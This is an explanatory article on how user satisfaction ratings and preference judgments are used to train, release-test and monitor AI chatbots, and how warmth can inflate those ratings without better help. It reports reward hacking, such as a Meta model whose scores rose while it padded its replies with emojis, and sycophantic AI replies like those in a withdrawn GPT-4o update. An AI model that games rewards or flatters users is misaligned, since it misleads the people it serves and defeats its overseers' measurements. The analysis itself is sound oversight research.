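# Satisfaction ratings as an oversight signal: telling a warm tone from real help

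## What do satisfaction ratings record, and how are they used to oversee AI systems?

A satisfaction rating is any score that a user gives an exchange, such as five stars on a survey or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Companies have long used these scores to judge human service agents, and now also use them to train and check AI systems. Suppose a customer writes to her phone company because it has charged her twice for March. The agent who replies, human or machine, thanks her for her patience, apologises for the worry and assures her that the company takes billing errors seriously. She gives five stars on the survey that follows, but learns from her next statement, in April, that nobody cancelled the second charge.

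She gave the five stars honestly. She had just had a pleasant exchange and probably believed that somebody would fix the charge. The company can fairly read the rating as a report on the agent's manners and her mood at that moment, but not as evidence that she got a refund.

### What companies ask customers

The customer satisfaction score, or CSAT, comes from a short survey. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improving IRS Telephone Service* (2024), companies usually send the survey within one business day of a customer's call and mostly use a five-point scale. The score is the share of customers who choose the top answers. The IRS, the US tax agency, counts a 4 or a 5 as positive, so if 80 of 100 callers pick one of those, it reports 80 percent. A 5 given for a refund raises the score as much as a 5 given for a nice apology. Morgan and Rego (2006) noted that managers commonly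 use scores of this kind to set goals and monitor performance.

Likelihood-to-recommend scores measure customers' opinion of the company as a whole, so prices and past experience can affect them as easily as a recent call. The best known is the Net Promoter Score, popularised by the consultancy Bain & Company, which has presented it as the one number a business needs to grow. Customers rate how likely they are to recommend the company to a friend or colleague on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 7 or 8 are "passives", and those who answer 0 to 6 are "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. If 100 customers include 50 promoters, 30 passives and 20 detractors, the score is +30.

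Businesses have a decent reason to collect satisfaction ratings. De Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel (2015), in *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention*, surveyed customers of 93 Dutch service firms and checked two years later who had stayed. The best single predictor overall was whether a customer had given one of the top two answers on a seven-point satisfaction question. But customers can stay for years with a company that overcharges them, particularly if they never read their statements.

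First-contact resolution is the share of customers whose problem the company solves without a second contact. It comes closest to measuring whether the customer got the refund, though somebody still has to decide what counts as solved. TechTarget, a technology news site, says either the customer or the company may decide, and gives the example of a rule that counts a problem as solved if the customer is silent for 30 days. The IRS uses two methods, according to its reply to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. One uses survey answers on whether the taxpayer's needs were met and whether the call will prevent another, so it is also a satisfaction rating. The other counts a call or office visit as a success if the agency records no further call or visit within 90 days. This second method doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but it counts taxpayers who gave up the same as those who got an answer.

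Callers seem able to judge the representative separately from the outcome when asked about each. Arizona's tax department asks callers three questions, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service reports the averages from 58,187 responses in 2024. The representative's service scored 4.5 out of 5, resolution of the caller's concerns scored 3.9, and the wait scored 3.4. These averages don't show how many callers with an unresolved problem gave the representative full marks, but a company that asked only about the representative would get a more favorable picture than Arizona does.

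Satisfaction ratings depend on who answers and when, as much as on the wording. Only about 1.9 percent of the callers in the IRS's main telephone survey responded. *Measuring user satisfaction*, a UK government guidance page, warns that the end of a transaction is often not the end of the service. Someone who claims Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after others, finishes the form long before learning whether the claim succeeded. The same government once collected feedback from a page that people reached only after completing the service, a method the team itself called "a good way to make our services look really good" (quoted in Jarrett, 2015, *Total Survey Error for non specialists*).

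### Thumbs, hearts and choices between two answers

Most AI products collect less feedback from each user than a survey does. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features, most often through a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Any user can click, usually right after reading the answer, but it is less clear what the click refers to. When the researchers interviewed 13 eBay users, some thought the thumbs rated the text on the screen and others thought they rated the whole feature.

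Most users don't rate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that users of the company's chatbot attached a heart to roughly 0.1 percent of its messages. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left one as a way of saying goodbye. The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Like the Dutch survey, this tests whether users who give more positive feedback are more likely to return, not whether the answers were right.

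Preference data come from a different task, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The people choosing are often paid annotators who follow written guidelines while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists side-by-side choices by ordinary users among the company's measures. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats the other's, with 50 percent as a tie.

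Both answers respond to the same prompt, so a preference can't come from one user having had an easier question. The answers may still differ in many ways, and the guidelines define which counts as "better". In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank replies from Meta's social chat characters by how engaging they were. The team threw out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that these features would not drive the result. The choices were still noisy. A model trained to predict them matched a single annotator's pick about 60 percent of the time, and about 71 percent on pairs where three annotators had all agreed.

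### How judgments become training

No company can put a person in front of every answer a model writes during training, so engineers build a stand-in. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score answers, and the method that uses its scores to train another model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline it goes like this:

1. Annotators compare pairs of answers and record which one they prefer.
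2. Engineers take a language model and alter it so that it produces a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. They adjust it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
3. The chat model writes answers to fresh prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then steps 3 and 4 repeat many times, often with a penalty that keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it began.

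Step 2 usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal rewards, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 0.73, and a lead of two points to about 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. If annotators lean even slightly toward kinder replies, kinder replies receive higher rewards, including on prompts where the problem has not been fixed.

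A heart or a thumb rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so training a model on clicks requires a slightly different method. Han and colleagues assembled a million conversations, a tenth of them ending in a reply with a heart, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one. High-scoring replies tended to be emotionally rich and empathetic, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style.

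In practice, developers combine such a score with other signals. The Meta team gave its helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and its safety reward 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. OpenAI describes a similar mixture of correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so engineers can reward correctness directly. To check the result of a billing complaint, someone would have to look in the billing system, and none of the four steps above includes that.

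### Reward, release test, monitor

An oversight signal is a measurement that a company uses to train a system, approve its release or monitor it in use. Companies use satisfaction ratings for all three purposes, and a mistaken rating causes a different kind of harm in each.

When a rating is used as a training reward, it affects every later conversation, including those with people who never rated anything. Training also reinforces whatever raises the score, so a small bias in the ratings can grow into a large habit. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in ways that do not serve its purpose. This is hard to detect from the inside because the score improves as the product gets worse. Nie and colleagues found a case in the twelfth version of their model. On prompts from real users, their reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above those of the previous version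 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual range. Depth of engagement among real users then fell by 2.9 percent, and the replies had filled up with emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Fixing a fault like this requires new data and another round of training.

The live comparison that exposed the twelfth version was an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Meta's tests ran for seven days, typically with 10 percent of traffic on each version. Developers can also use ratings to screen a model before any user sees it. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier models on a fixed set of prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between those scores and the later change in hearts. They advised using the scores only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

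A release test can pass a worse model or block a better one. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that its trial users had liked, then withdrew it within days. When a worse model passes, all users have the faulty model until somebody notices. A test can also block a blunter model that would have fixed more problems, and this error is hard to notice because users can't complain about a model they never used. A short test makes both errors more likely because it can end before users discover that their ratings were mistaken, which took the customer with the double charge about a month.

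Once a system is live, the danger of relying on satisfaction ratings is that managers will notice problems late. The IRS asks people who use its chatbots and voicebots whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. In its follow-up to *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service urged the agency to measure service quality and resolution too, and objected that its post-call surveys miss many unsuccessful contacts, such as calls that cut out. If the people with unsolved problems are the ones who don't answer, the average rating can hold steady while the service gets worse. Ratings can also raise false alarms. A bot that correctly tells a taxpayer she owes money may get poor ratings for it, and a manager who responds to those ratings will change something that worked.

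The worst arrangement is to use one rating, such as hearts, to train the model, decide whether to release it and monitor it on the dashboard afterwards. No check would then catch a fault in what hearts measure, because every check uses hearts.

### Telling warmth from agreement

Much of the research on ratings depends on distinguishing several properties of a reply that can vary separately. Outcome is whether the reply solved the problem or answered the question correctly. Tone is how the reply says something, as opposed to what it says, and warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Agreement is siding with the user's view or conduct, so it is part of the content. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the evidence does not warrant.

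In the double charge example, the customer asks for her money back and mentions in passing that she thinks her recent change of plan caused the mistake.

| What changes | The agent's reply | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | "I have cancelled the second charge." | The refund arrives. |
| Outcome | The same words | The cancellation failed, and no refund arrives. |
| Tone, but not warmth | "Second charge cancelled! All done!" | The refund arrives. |
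| Warmth | "I'm sorry, paying twice is a real nuisance. I have cancelled the second charge." | The refund arrives. |
| Agreement | "I have cancelled the second charge. Your change of plan caused it, as you thought." | The refund arrives, and the billing log shows that she is right. |
| Sycophancy | The same words as for agreement | The refund arrives, but the log shows a fault in the card system. |

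The agent who agrees with her here does so in a flat voice. Another could contradict her kindly, telling her that the plan change was a sensible guess but that the log points to the card system. So when an experimenter compares a warm, agreeing reply with a cool, disagreeing one and the first gets better ratings, the experimenter can't tell whether people were rewarding the warmth or the agreement.

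Two rows of the table repeat an earlier reply word for word. On the day, the customer can't tell from the reply whether her refund succeeded or failed, and anyone who hasn't seen the log can't tell sycophancy from deserved agreement. She can see and react to the reply's tone, warmth and agreement. She can correct her opinion when the April statement comes, but a paid annotator comparing two transcripts never sees that statement.

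## How can a warmer tone raise a rating when the help is no better?

Take two invented support systems. System A answers plainly and solves 80 percent of its cases, while system B answers warmly and solves 70 percent. They get the same mix of cases, and for now every user clicks either thumbs-up or thumbs-down afterwards. The chance of a thumbs-up depends on the tone and on whether the system solved the case:

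| | Case solved | Case not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tone (A) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Warm tone (B) | 0.85 | 0.45 |

A's share of thumbs-up is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60. B's is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.73. B scores 13 points higher, although it leaves 30% of cases unsolved, compared with 20% for A.

The 13-point difference combines a loss from solving fewer cases with a larger gain from warmth. A system as plain as A that solved only 70 percent of cases, like B, would score 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.55. Solving fewer cases therefore lowers the score by 5 points, and switching to a warm tone then raises it by 18. If the tone changes first, the score rises by 17 points to 0.77, and solving fewer cases then lowers it by 4. The order matters because solving a case raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 points when the tone is plain but by only 40 when it is warm. In this example,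 warmth raises the score and also makes it less sensitive to help.

B's solution rate could drop from 70 percent to 37.5 percent before its rating fell to A's level. A thumbs-up for B is also weaker evidence that the user's problem was solved, because about 82 percent of B's thumbs-ups come from users with solved problems, compared with about 93 percent of A's.

These numbers are all made up, based on the assumption that warmth raises the chance of a thumbs-up in both columns. Warmth might do this for several reasons.

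### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency of one liked trait to raise judgments of unrelated traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing how closely ratings of different qualities went together. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a book on selecting workers, gives some of his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.) A cadet's build probably has less to do with his intelligence than a correlation of 0.51 suggests.

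Figures like these don't prove that the judge made a mistake, though, because the brighter cadets may really have been the better leaders. Psychologists call a real connection between traits "true halo" and one that exists only in the rater's head "illusory halo". *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argued that researchers had failed to separate the two, and suggested that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* tested the effect of true halo using sets of videotapes that differed widely in how related the traits really were. These differences had only a small effect on how closely the ratings were related, so raters seem to supply much of the connection themselves.

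An experiment can avoid the problem because the experimenter decides who sees the warm version. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian with a fairly strong French accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed discussion and thought students benefited from his assignments. The other half saw him play a cold teacher who allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

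The average liking score, on an eight-point scale, was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. A large majority of the students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while a large majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. His mannerisms divided the groups in much the same way. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and the overwhelming majority of the cold group disliked it.

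Nisbett and Wilson checked whether the man on the tapes had simply smiled more when he was being warm. They showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. The difference in the first group's ratings must therefore have come from what they heard. This test couldn't check his accent, which he may have softened in the warm role.

The students didn't notice this. Most of those the researchers asked said that how much they liked the teacher had no effect on their other ratings. The students who saw the cold version even reversed cause and effect, reporting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. When the researchers pressed the point afterwards, one woman insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". A user who sincerely believes she is rating only the help she got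 may be mistaken in the same way.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about service ratings. The warm and cold teachers differed in what they said as well as how they said it, and a student could reasonably prefer a teacher who welcomes discussion. Also, nobody rated how well the teachers taught. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* is closer to a test of how people judge help. In that study, people who had been told that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than people who had been told he was cold. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, in which male students graded an essay higher if they believed that an attractive woman had written it. The effect was very pronounced when the essay was poor. If warmth worked the same way, it would raise a system's ratings most in the cases it handled badly. The example assumes this pattern,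 with warmth adding 15 points in solved cases and 25 in unsolved ones.

A chatbot's warmth seems to have a real but small effect on how people rate its help. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people chatted with a model instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, minimal, medium or maximal competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of the model's competence by 0.40 on a seven-point scale and of its usefulness by 0.53. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised each by about 3 points. Nearly all of warmth's effect came between minimal and medium, so a system that is already friendly may gain little from being warmer. The study didn't hold the content of the replies fixed, so a warmer chatbot may also have told people different things, and some of the 0.53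 increase in rated usefulness could be a fair response to that.

### Judging what the user cannot see

A user who isn't influenced by the halo effect might still rate a warm reply higher, because she has to guess whether the help will work and the tone is one of her few clues.

Psychologists describe this kind of guess with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of Fritz Heider's. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person infers something she can't observe directly, called the criterion, from things she can observe, called cues. A cue's validity is how closely it is related to the criterion, and its utilization is how heavily the person relies on it. In the billing example, the criterion is whether the refund will arrive, and the cues include the apology, the agent's confidence, the amount of detail and perhaps a reference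 number.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. A formula from the 1960s breaks such a result into parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

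Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues would predict the truth, and Rs measures how consistently the judge applies her weights. G measures how closely her weights match the best ones. C reflects whatever the weighted sums leave out, such as a cue the researcher forgot to record. When C is close to zero, accuracy is roughly the product of the other three.

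*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 judgment settings in 78 papers. Mean accuracy was 0.55, with G (how well judges weighted the cues) at 0.81, Re (how well the cues predicted the outcome) at 0.79 and Rs (how consistent judges were) at 0.80. So people judge fairly well when the cues are good. But suppose the visible features of a support reply could predict the refund with a correlation of at most 0.5. A user who weighed them perfectly would reach 0.5. If she relied so much on warmth that her G fell to 0.6, and she was as consistent as the average judge, she would reach 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

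Warmth could have some validity as a cue among human agents, because an agent who takes the trouble to apologise may also take the trouble to check that the cancellation went through. A chatbot can easily add the same apology to every reply, including the replies that fail. The cue then loses its validity, but users who learned to trust it from people will go on trusting it until something corrects them. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges learn best when someone tells them how the cues relate to the truth, but hardly anyone tells chatbot users this.

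Length is one such cue in AI answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people, comparing answers to the same prompt. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of informativeness, was almost unrelated to that perception. The researchers did not check whether the longer answers were more accurate, so the study shows that people used length as a cue but not whether the cue is valid.

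*Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether reviews were truthful or deceptive, a task where the validity of each cue was known. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, every model tested took long, detailed reviews for truthful ones, though length and detail had a correlation of only 0.03 with the truth. The models ignored the best single cue, first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −0.33. A company that replaces its human raters with a model may therefore just get a different set of badly weighted cues.

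It is less clear whether users take warmth itself as a sign that an answer is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was right half the time. One group saw the same answers rewritten with an "Amazing question!", some emojis and a friendly offer to say more. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person would adopt its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to accept any answer.

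The same three researchers then got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), where 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a flood budget that experts had recommended. An assistant gave everyone the same arguments against the experts' recommendation. Adding praise, greetings and emojis made the assistant less persuasive and didn't detectably change how often people followed it. One difference is that people in the flood task could compare the assistant's opinion with the experts', while people in the quiz had only what they knew or looked up. Neither experiment measured how satisfied people were. Together they only weakly support the idea that people take warmth as a sign that an assistant is right.

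### Rating before the outcome is known

The customer with the double charge gave five stars before her April statement came, so she could only rate how she expected the problem to turn out. A warm assurance can raise that expectation, and the rating with it.

This suggests asking users later, an easy remedy that would help only partly in the two-system example. Suppose the company waits until all users know their outcomes, and the thumbs-up rate among B's users with unsolved cases then falls from 0.45 to 0.20, the same as A's. B's score drops from 73 to 65.5 percent, which still beats A's 60. The other 10.5 points of the tone effect come from users whose problems B did solve. They got their refunds and enjoyed the exchange more, so waiting gives them no reason to change their ratings.

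Research on delay in workplace appraisal isn't much help here. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* found that the delays it studied had few strong effects on ratings, but delay in such a study tests the rater's memory of a performance. A phone company that waits for the April statement before asking for ratings gives its customers new information.

Some users could find out sooner by checking, particularly when they ask a factual question. In the quiz experiment, Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to every answer and recorded which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference. When people who never check give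 a thumbs-up, they are rating how right the answer sounded.

### Who clicks at all

So far every user has rated. In practice few do, and what matters then is whether happy and unhappy users click at the same rate:

odds of thumbs-up among clicks = odds of thumbs-up among all users × (click rate of happy users ÷ click rate of unhappy users)

Suppose that one in ten of A's users clicks, whether happy or not, so A's score stays at 60 percent. B's happy users click at the same rate, but its unhappy users click half as often because it feels rude to mark down an assistant with such a warm tone. For every 73 thumbs-up, B then gets 13.5 thumbs-down instead of 27, and its score rises from 73 to 84 percent even though no one is happier or better helped.

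The bias can also lower B's score. If B's unhappy users feel misled by its kindness and click twice as often as its happy ones, B's score falls to about 57 percent, below A's. A company that looks only at the clicks can't tell whether the bias raised or lowered B's score. Collecting more clicks won't help, because even a million clicks from an unrepresentative mix of users give a precise but wrong score.

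Reactions with no negative option, such as the hearts in Meta's chatbot, are even more exposed to self-selection. A heart count depends on how many people choose to click, and a warm closing line can prompt them to. But self-selection can't explain everything, because the people in the data that Chen and colleagues analysed rated every answer they were shown and still gave longer answers higher scores.

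### Choosing the best-rated of many candidates

A company that compares A with B makes one mistake, and it costs 10 points of problem-solving. Developers usually have more than two candidates, such as different versions of a model or different replies to one prompt, and they keep whichever scores highest. To see how this adds to the trouble, suppose each candidate gets a rating

R = H + bW

where

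- H is how much the candidate helps, and W is how warm it is;
- b is the number of rating points that one unit of warmth adds, with help measured in the same points;
- sH, sW and sR are the standard deviations of help, warmth and rating, meaning how widely the candidates spread on each;
- r is the correlation between help and warmth across the candidates;
- i is the selection intensity, a term from plant and animal breeding. It is how far above the average the winner's rating will lie, on average, in standard deviations.

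The developers pick the candidate with the highest R. Its help will exceed the average candidate's, in expectation, by

gain in help = i × (sH² + b × r × sH × sW) / sR

with sR = √(sH² + b² × sW² + 2 × b × r × sH × sW).

The formula is the product of two quantities. The first is how far the winner's rating lies above the average, which is i × sR. The second is how much a candidate's expected help rises with each extra point of rating. This is the covariance of H and R divided by the variance of R, or (sH² + b × r × sH × sW) / sR².

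Now let sH = 1 and b × sW = 2, so that warmth moves the ratings twice as much as help does. For the best of 16 candidates, i is about 1.77, and for the best of 100 about 2.51. The gains in help, in standard deviations, are:

| How the developers choose | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By help alone | +1.77 | +2.51 |
| By rating, with r = 0 | +0.79 | +1.12 |
| By rating, with r = −0.6 | −0.22 | −0.31 |

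If help and warmth are unrelated, choosing by rating still improves help, but by less than half as much as choosing on help directly. The winner's rating goes up by 3.95 points, of which 3.16 are warmth. If warmer candidates tend to help less, the winner can be less helpful than a candidate picked at random, which happens with these numbers once r falls below −0.5. A longer search then does more damage, because i multiplies the rest of the formula, which is now negative. Developers can produce a negative r themselves if training for warmth reduces accuracy, as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found it can.

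The formula assumes that help and warmth follow a joint normal distribution, that the candidates are independent draws from it, and that b is the same for all of them. The two-system example slightly violates the last assumption, since warmth there adds more when the system fails. The formula also leaves out random noise in the ratings, which would widen sR and shrink every gain or loss in the two rating rows. A company can reduce noise by asking more users, but this doesn't change the term bW. Finally, the formula describes a single choice from a fixed set. Training with a reward model repeats something like that choice many times, and the spreads and the correlation may change during training.

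The result depends on the ratio of b × sW to sH, and the invented ratio of 2 may look extreme. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, the full range of warmth moved rated usefulness by 0.53 points and the full range of competence moved it by 3.02, a ratio of about 0.18. At that ratio, with r = 0, the formula gives the highest-rated of 16 a gain of 1.74 standard deviations of help, almost the full 1.77. But those chatbots ranged from barely competent to as competent as the model could be. Sixteen versions of one product, all late in development, will differ far less in competence. If their spread in competence were a tenth as wide and their spread in warmth the same, the ratio would be about 1.8, even though users cared no more about warmth.

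## What have call centres learned about friendliness, resolution and satisfaction scores?

Call centres are a good place to check how closely warmth and help are related, because they often have a recording of what the agent said, the customer's rating, and a log of whether the customer got in touch again. Researchers have found that friendly wording can raise ratings by itself, at least in routine calls, but also that ratings are decent evidence of which agents solve problems.

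### Who decides that a problem is solved?

Comparing ratings with resolution requires a measure of resolution, and none of the usual measures is very good. The simplest is the note an agent writes when she closes a case. She knows what she typed into the billing system but may never learn whether it worked, and if her bonus depends on solved cases, she has a reason to count doubtful ones as solved. Companies also ask customers in a survey, but often before the customers can know the outcome. A company can also track whether customers contact it again, as the IRS does for 90 days.

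Researchers sometimes ask outsiders to judge resolution. In *When Language Matters* (Packard, Li and Berger, 2023), two judges read the transcript of each call and decided whether the agent had resolved the customer's main issue. This removes the influence of the agent's self-interest and the customer's mood, but a transcript doesn't show what happened after the call.

The case of the customer with the double charge could be counted as solved on all four measures. The agent may have recorded the charge as cancelled, and the customer and a judge reading the transcript would probably have agreed. A company that checks for repeat contact for only one or three days would have stopped long before her April statement came. The IRS's longer window would include her second call, but also many calls about new problems.

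The airline LATAM counts a new call within 24 hours as a repeat contact. Orellana, Magga and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics*, studied its calls about flight changes from Spanish-speaking countries in March and April 2023. People often call back from another phone or get a relative to do it, so the team linked customers who had shared a phone number and looked for a new call from anyone in the group. The new call didn't have to be about the same problem, so a passenger who changed her flight without trouble and rang the next morning about a suitcase would count as a repeat contact.

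A survey at the end of the call asked whether the agent had solved the problem and, separately, how satisfied the caller was on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper's counts make it possible to set callers' answers against what they did next:

| Caller's answer | No new call within 24 hours | New call within 24 hours | Share with a new call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 44,817 | 9,972 | 18% |
| Not solved | 16,171 | 10,738 | 40% |

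The two measures disagree on 32 percent of these calls. Nearly 10,000 callers said the agent had solved the problem, but they or someone close to them called again within a day. Some had probably been too optimistic, and others had a new question. More than 16,000 said the problem was not solved but didn't call again in that time. They may have given up, complained somewhere else or waited until the weekend. Neither measure is reliable enough to treat as the truth when judging the other.

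The missing ratings are a bigger worry, because about 45 percent of unrated calls led to another call within a day, compared with 25 percent of rated calls. The airline's average rating is therefore based on calls that tended to go better than the rest.

### How much a rating reveals about resolution

The LATAM ratings were informative all the same. Among callers who gave the top score of 5, 18 percent called again within a day, compared with 37 percent of those who gave a 0. This comparison can't show how much of the difference was the agent's doing, though, because an angry customer might give a low score and call again whatever the agent did. Orellana and colleagues found a way around this:

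1. LATAM's phone system sends the next caller in a queue to the first free agent, so callers don't choose whom they get.
2. For each call, the researchers calculated how the same agent's other callers had rated her.
3. They compared only calls that began within the same 20 minutes, because agents who work at busy times may get different callers from those who work at quiet ones.
4. They then checked whether callers who happened to reach a better-rated agent were less likely to call again.

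If one agent's callers report a solved problem 10 percentage points more often than another's, the estimate implies that the first agent's callers are about 6.6 points less likely to call again within a day. (The paper's prose at one point describes the change backwards, as a move from resolved to unresolved, but its regression results make the direction clear.) A simple comparison of callers who gave different answers would suggest a difference of only 2.2 points. The researchers got nearly the same results when they used satisfaction in place of reported resolution.

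One likely reason for the gap between 6.6 and 2.2 is that a single rating is noisier than an agent's average over many calls. Part of the noise comes from differences between customers. People who rated one call highly tended to rate their next call highly too, but reaching a better-rated agent the first time made no detectable difference to the second rating. Apparently, some customers rate more generously or have easier problems. A call centre can remove much of this noise by assigning callers to agents more or less at random and averaging many ratings for each agent.

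Averaging an agent's ratings doesn't remove the effect of tone, because an agent who is warm with everyone will have a higher average. Satisfaction and reported resolution predicted repeat calls about equally well, so the study doesn't show whether the better-rated agents solved more problems or were better at reassuring people. The effect of satisfaction shrank by about 10 points when the team extended the window for repeat calls from a day to a week, which fits with some of the reassurance wearing off. But most of the effect remained, and a pleasant manner alone seems unlikely to keep someone booked on the wrong flight from calling back for a week.

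Research on complaints also suggests that customers care a great deal about what they get. *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness* (Marinova, Singh and Singh, 2018) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Both found that outcomes such as compensation do most to restore a customer's satisfaction with a transaction, and one concluded that considerate treatment has a negligible effect, if any, on that kind of satisfaction.

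The link looks weaker in a call centre's routine figures. Feinberg, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center*, tested which operating measures predict caller satisfaction. The only two that did were the percentage of calls that agents closed on first contact and how often callers hung up before reaching anyone. Both relationships were weak, which surprised the researchers. This is less surprising if many closed calls, like the one about the double charge, didn't solve the caller's problem.

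So a satisfaction score partly reflects an agent's tone, but it is still useful. A manager choosing between two LATAM agents based only on their average ratings would do well to pick the one with the higher rating. That choice would be much less reliable if one of them had just taken a course in sounding friendly.

### Changing only the words

Packard and colleagues tested roughly what such a course might do. They took transcripts of five real calls to an online retailer and rewrote the agent's lines in the first and last quarter of each, adding warmer words and phrases such as "no worries". They gave 686 people either an original or a rewritten transcript and asked how satisfied they would be with the employee. Average satisfaction was 4.61 out of 7 for the originals and 5.10 for the warmer versions.

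That is a gain of half a point for the same help. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth raised its rated usefulness by a similar amount, 0.53 points, although the questions were different.

In a smaller experiment, 146 people read an invented conversation about a shipping problem. The agent opened either by asking how she might assist or by hoping that the customer was enjoying the day, and the warmer version also had a warmer ending. It raised satisfaction from 5.87 to 6.30 and ratings of the agent's helpfulness from 5.84 to 6.14. The difference in helpfulness only just reached statistical significance, but a later experiment with the same comparison found a larger one, 5.54 compared with 4.87. Warmth also raised ratings when the retailer in this research asked its callers about helpfulness, so a company can't avoid the influence of tone by asking "How helpful was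 the agent?" instead of "How satisfied are you?"

When agents used warm words mattered as much as whether they used them. The researchers had first analysed 185 calls to the retailer and 204 to a US airline, using software that counts emotional words and words about thinking at each point in a conversation. Customers gave better ratings when agents used more emotional words at the beginning and end and more words about thinking in the middle. In the retailer's calls, this held after the researchers allowed for whether the judges thought the agent had resolved the issue. These analyses are weak evidence by themselves, because they covered only about 200 calls from each company and had to allow for dozens of other influences, so most of the support for the finding comes from the experiments.

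One of the experiments compared all eight ways of arranging warm and competent wording across the beginning, middle and end of a call. Warm, then competent, then warm again scored highest. In another, both scripts contained the same number of warm words. Moving those words from the middle to the beginning and end raised satisfaction from 5.06 to 5.74, even though the agent was no kinder overall and no more useful.

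The people in these experiments were reading about someone else's problem, and a person with a real problem may have less patience. Marinova and colleagues studied customers under much more pressure. They used 102 filmed exchanges from *Airline*, a television series that followed easyJet staff in Britain and Southwest staff in the United States as they dealt with passengers who had missed check-in or lost their bags. They scored the employees' words for "solving work" (talk that signals competence and action) and "relational work" (courtesy and sympathy). Assistants judged the passengers' satisfaction from their faces, posture and gestures in short clips with the sound off, and nobody surveyed the passengers themselves.

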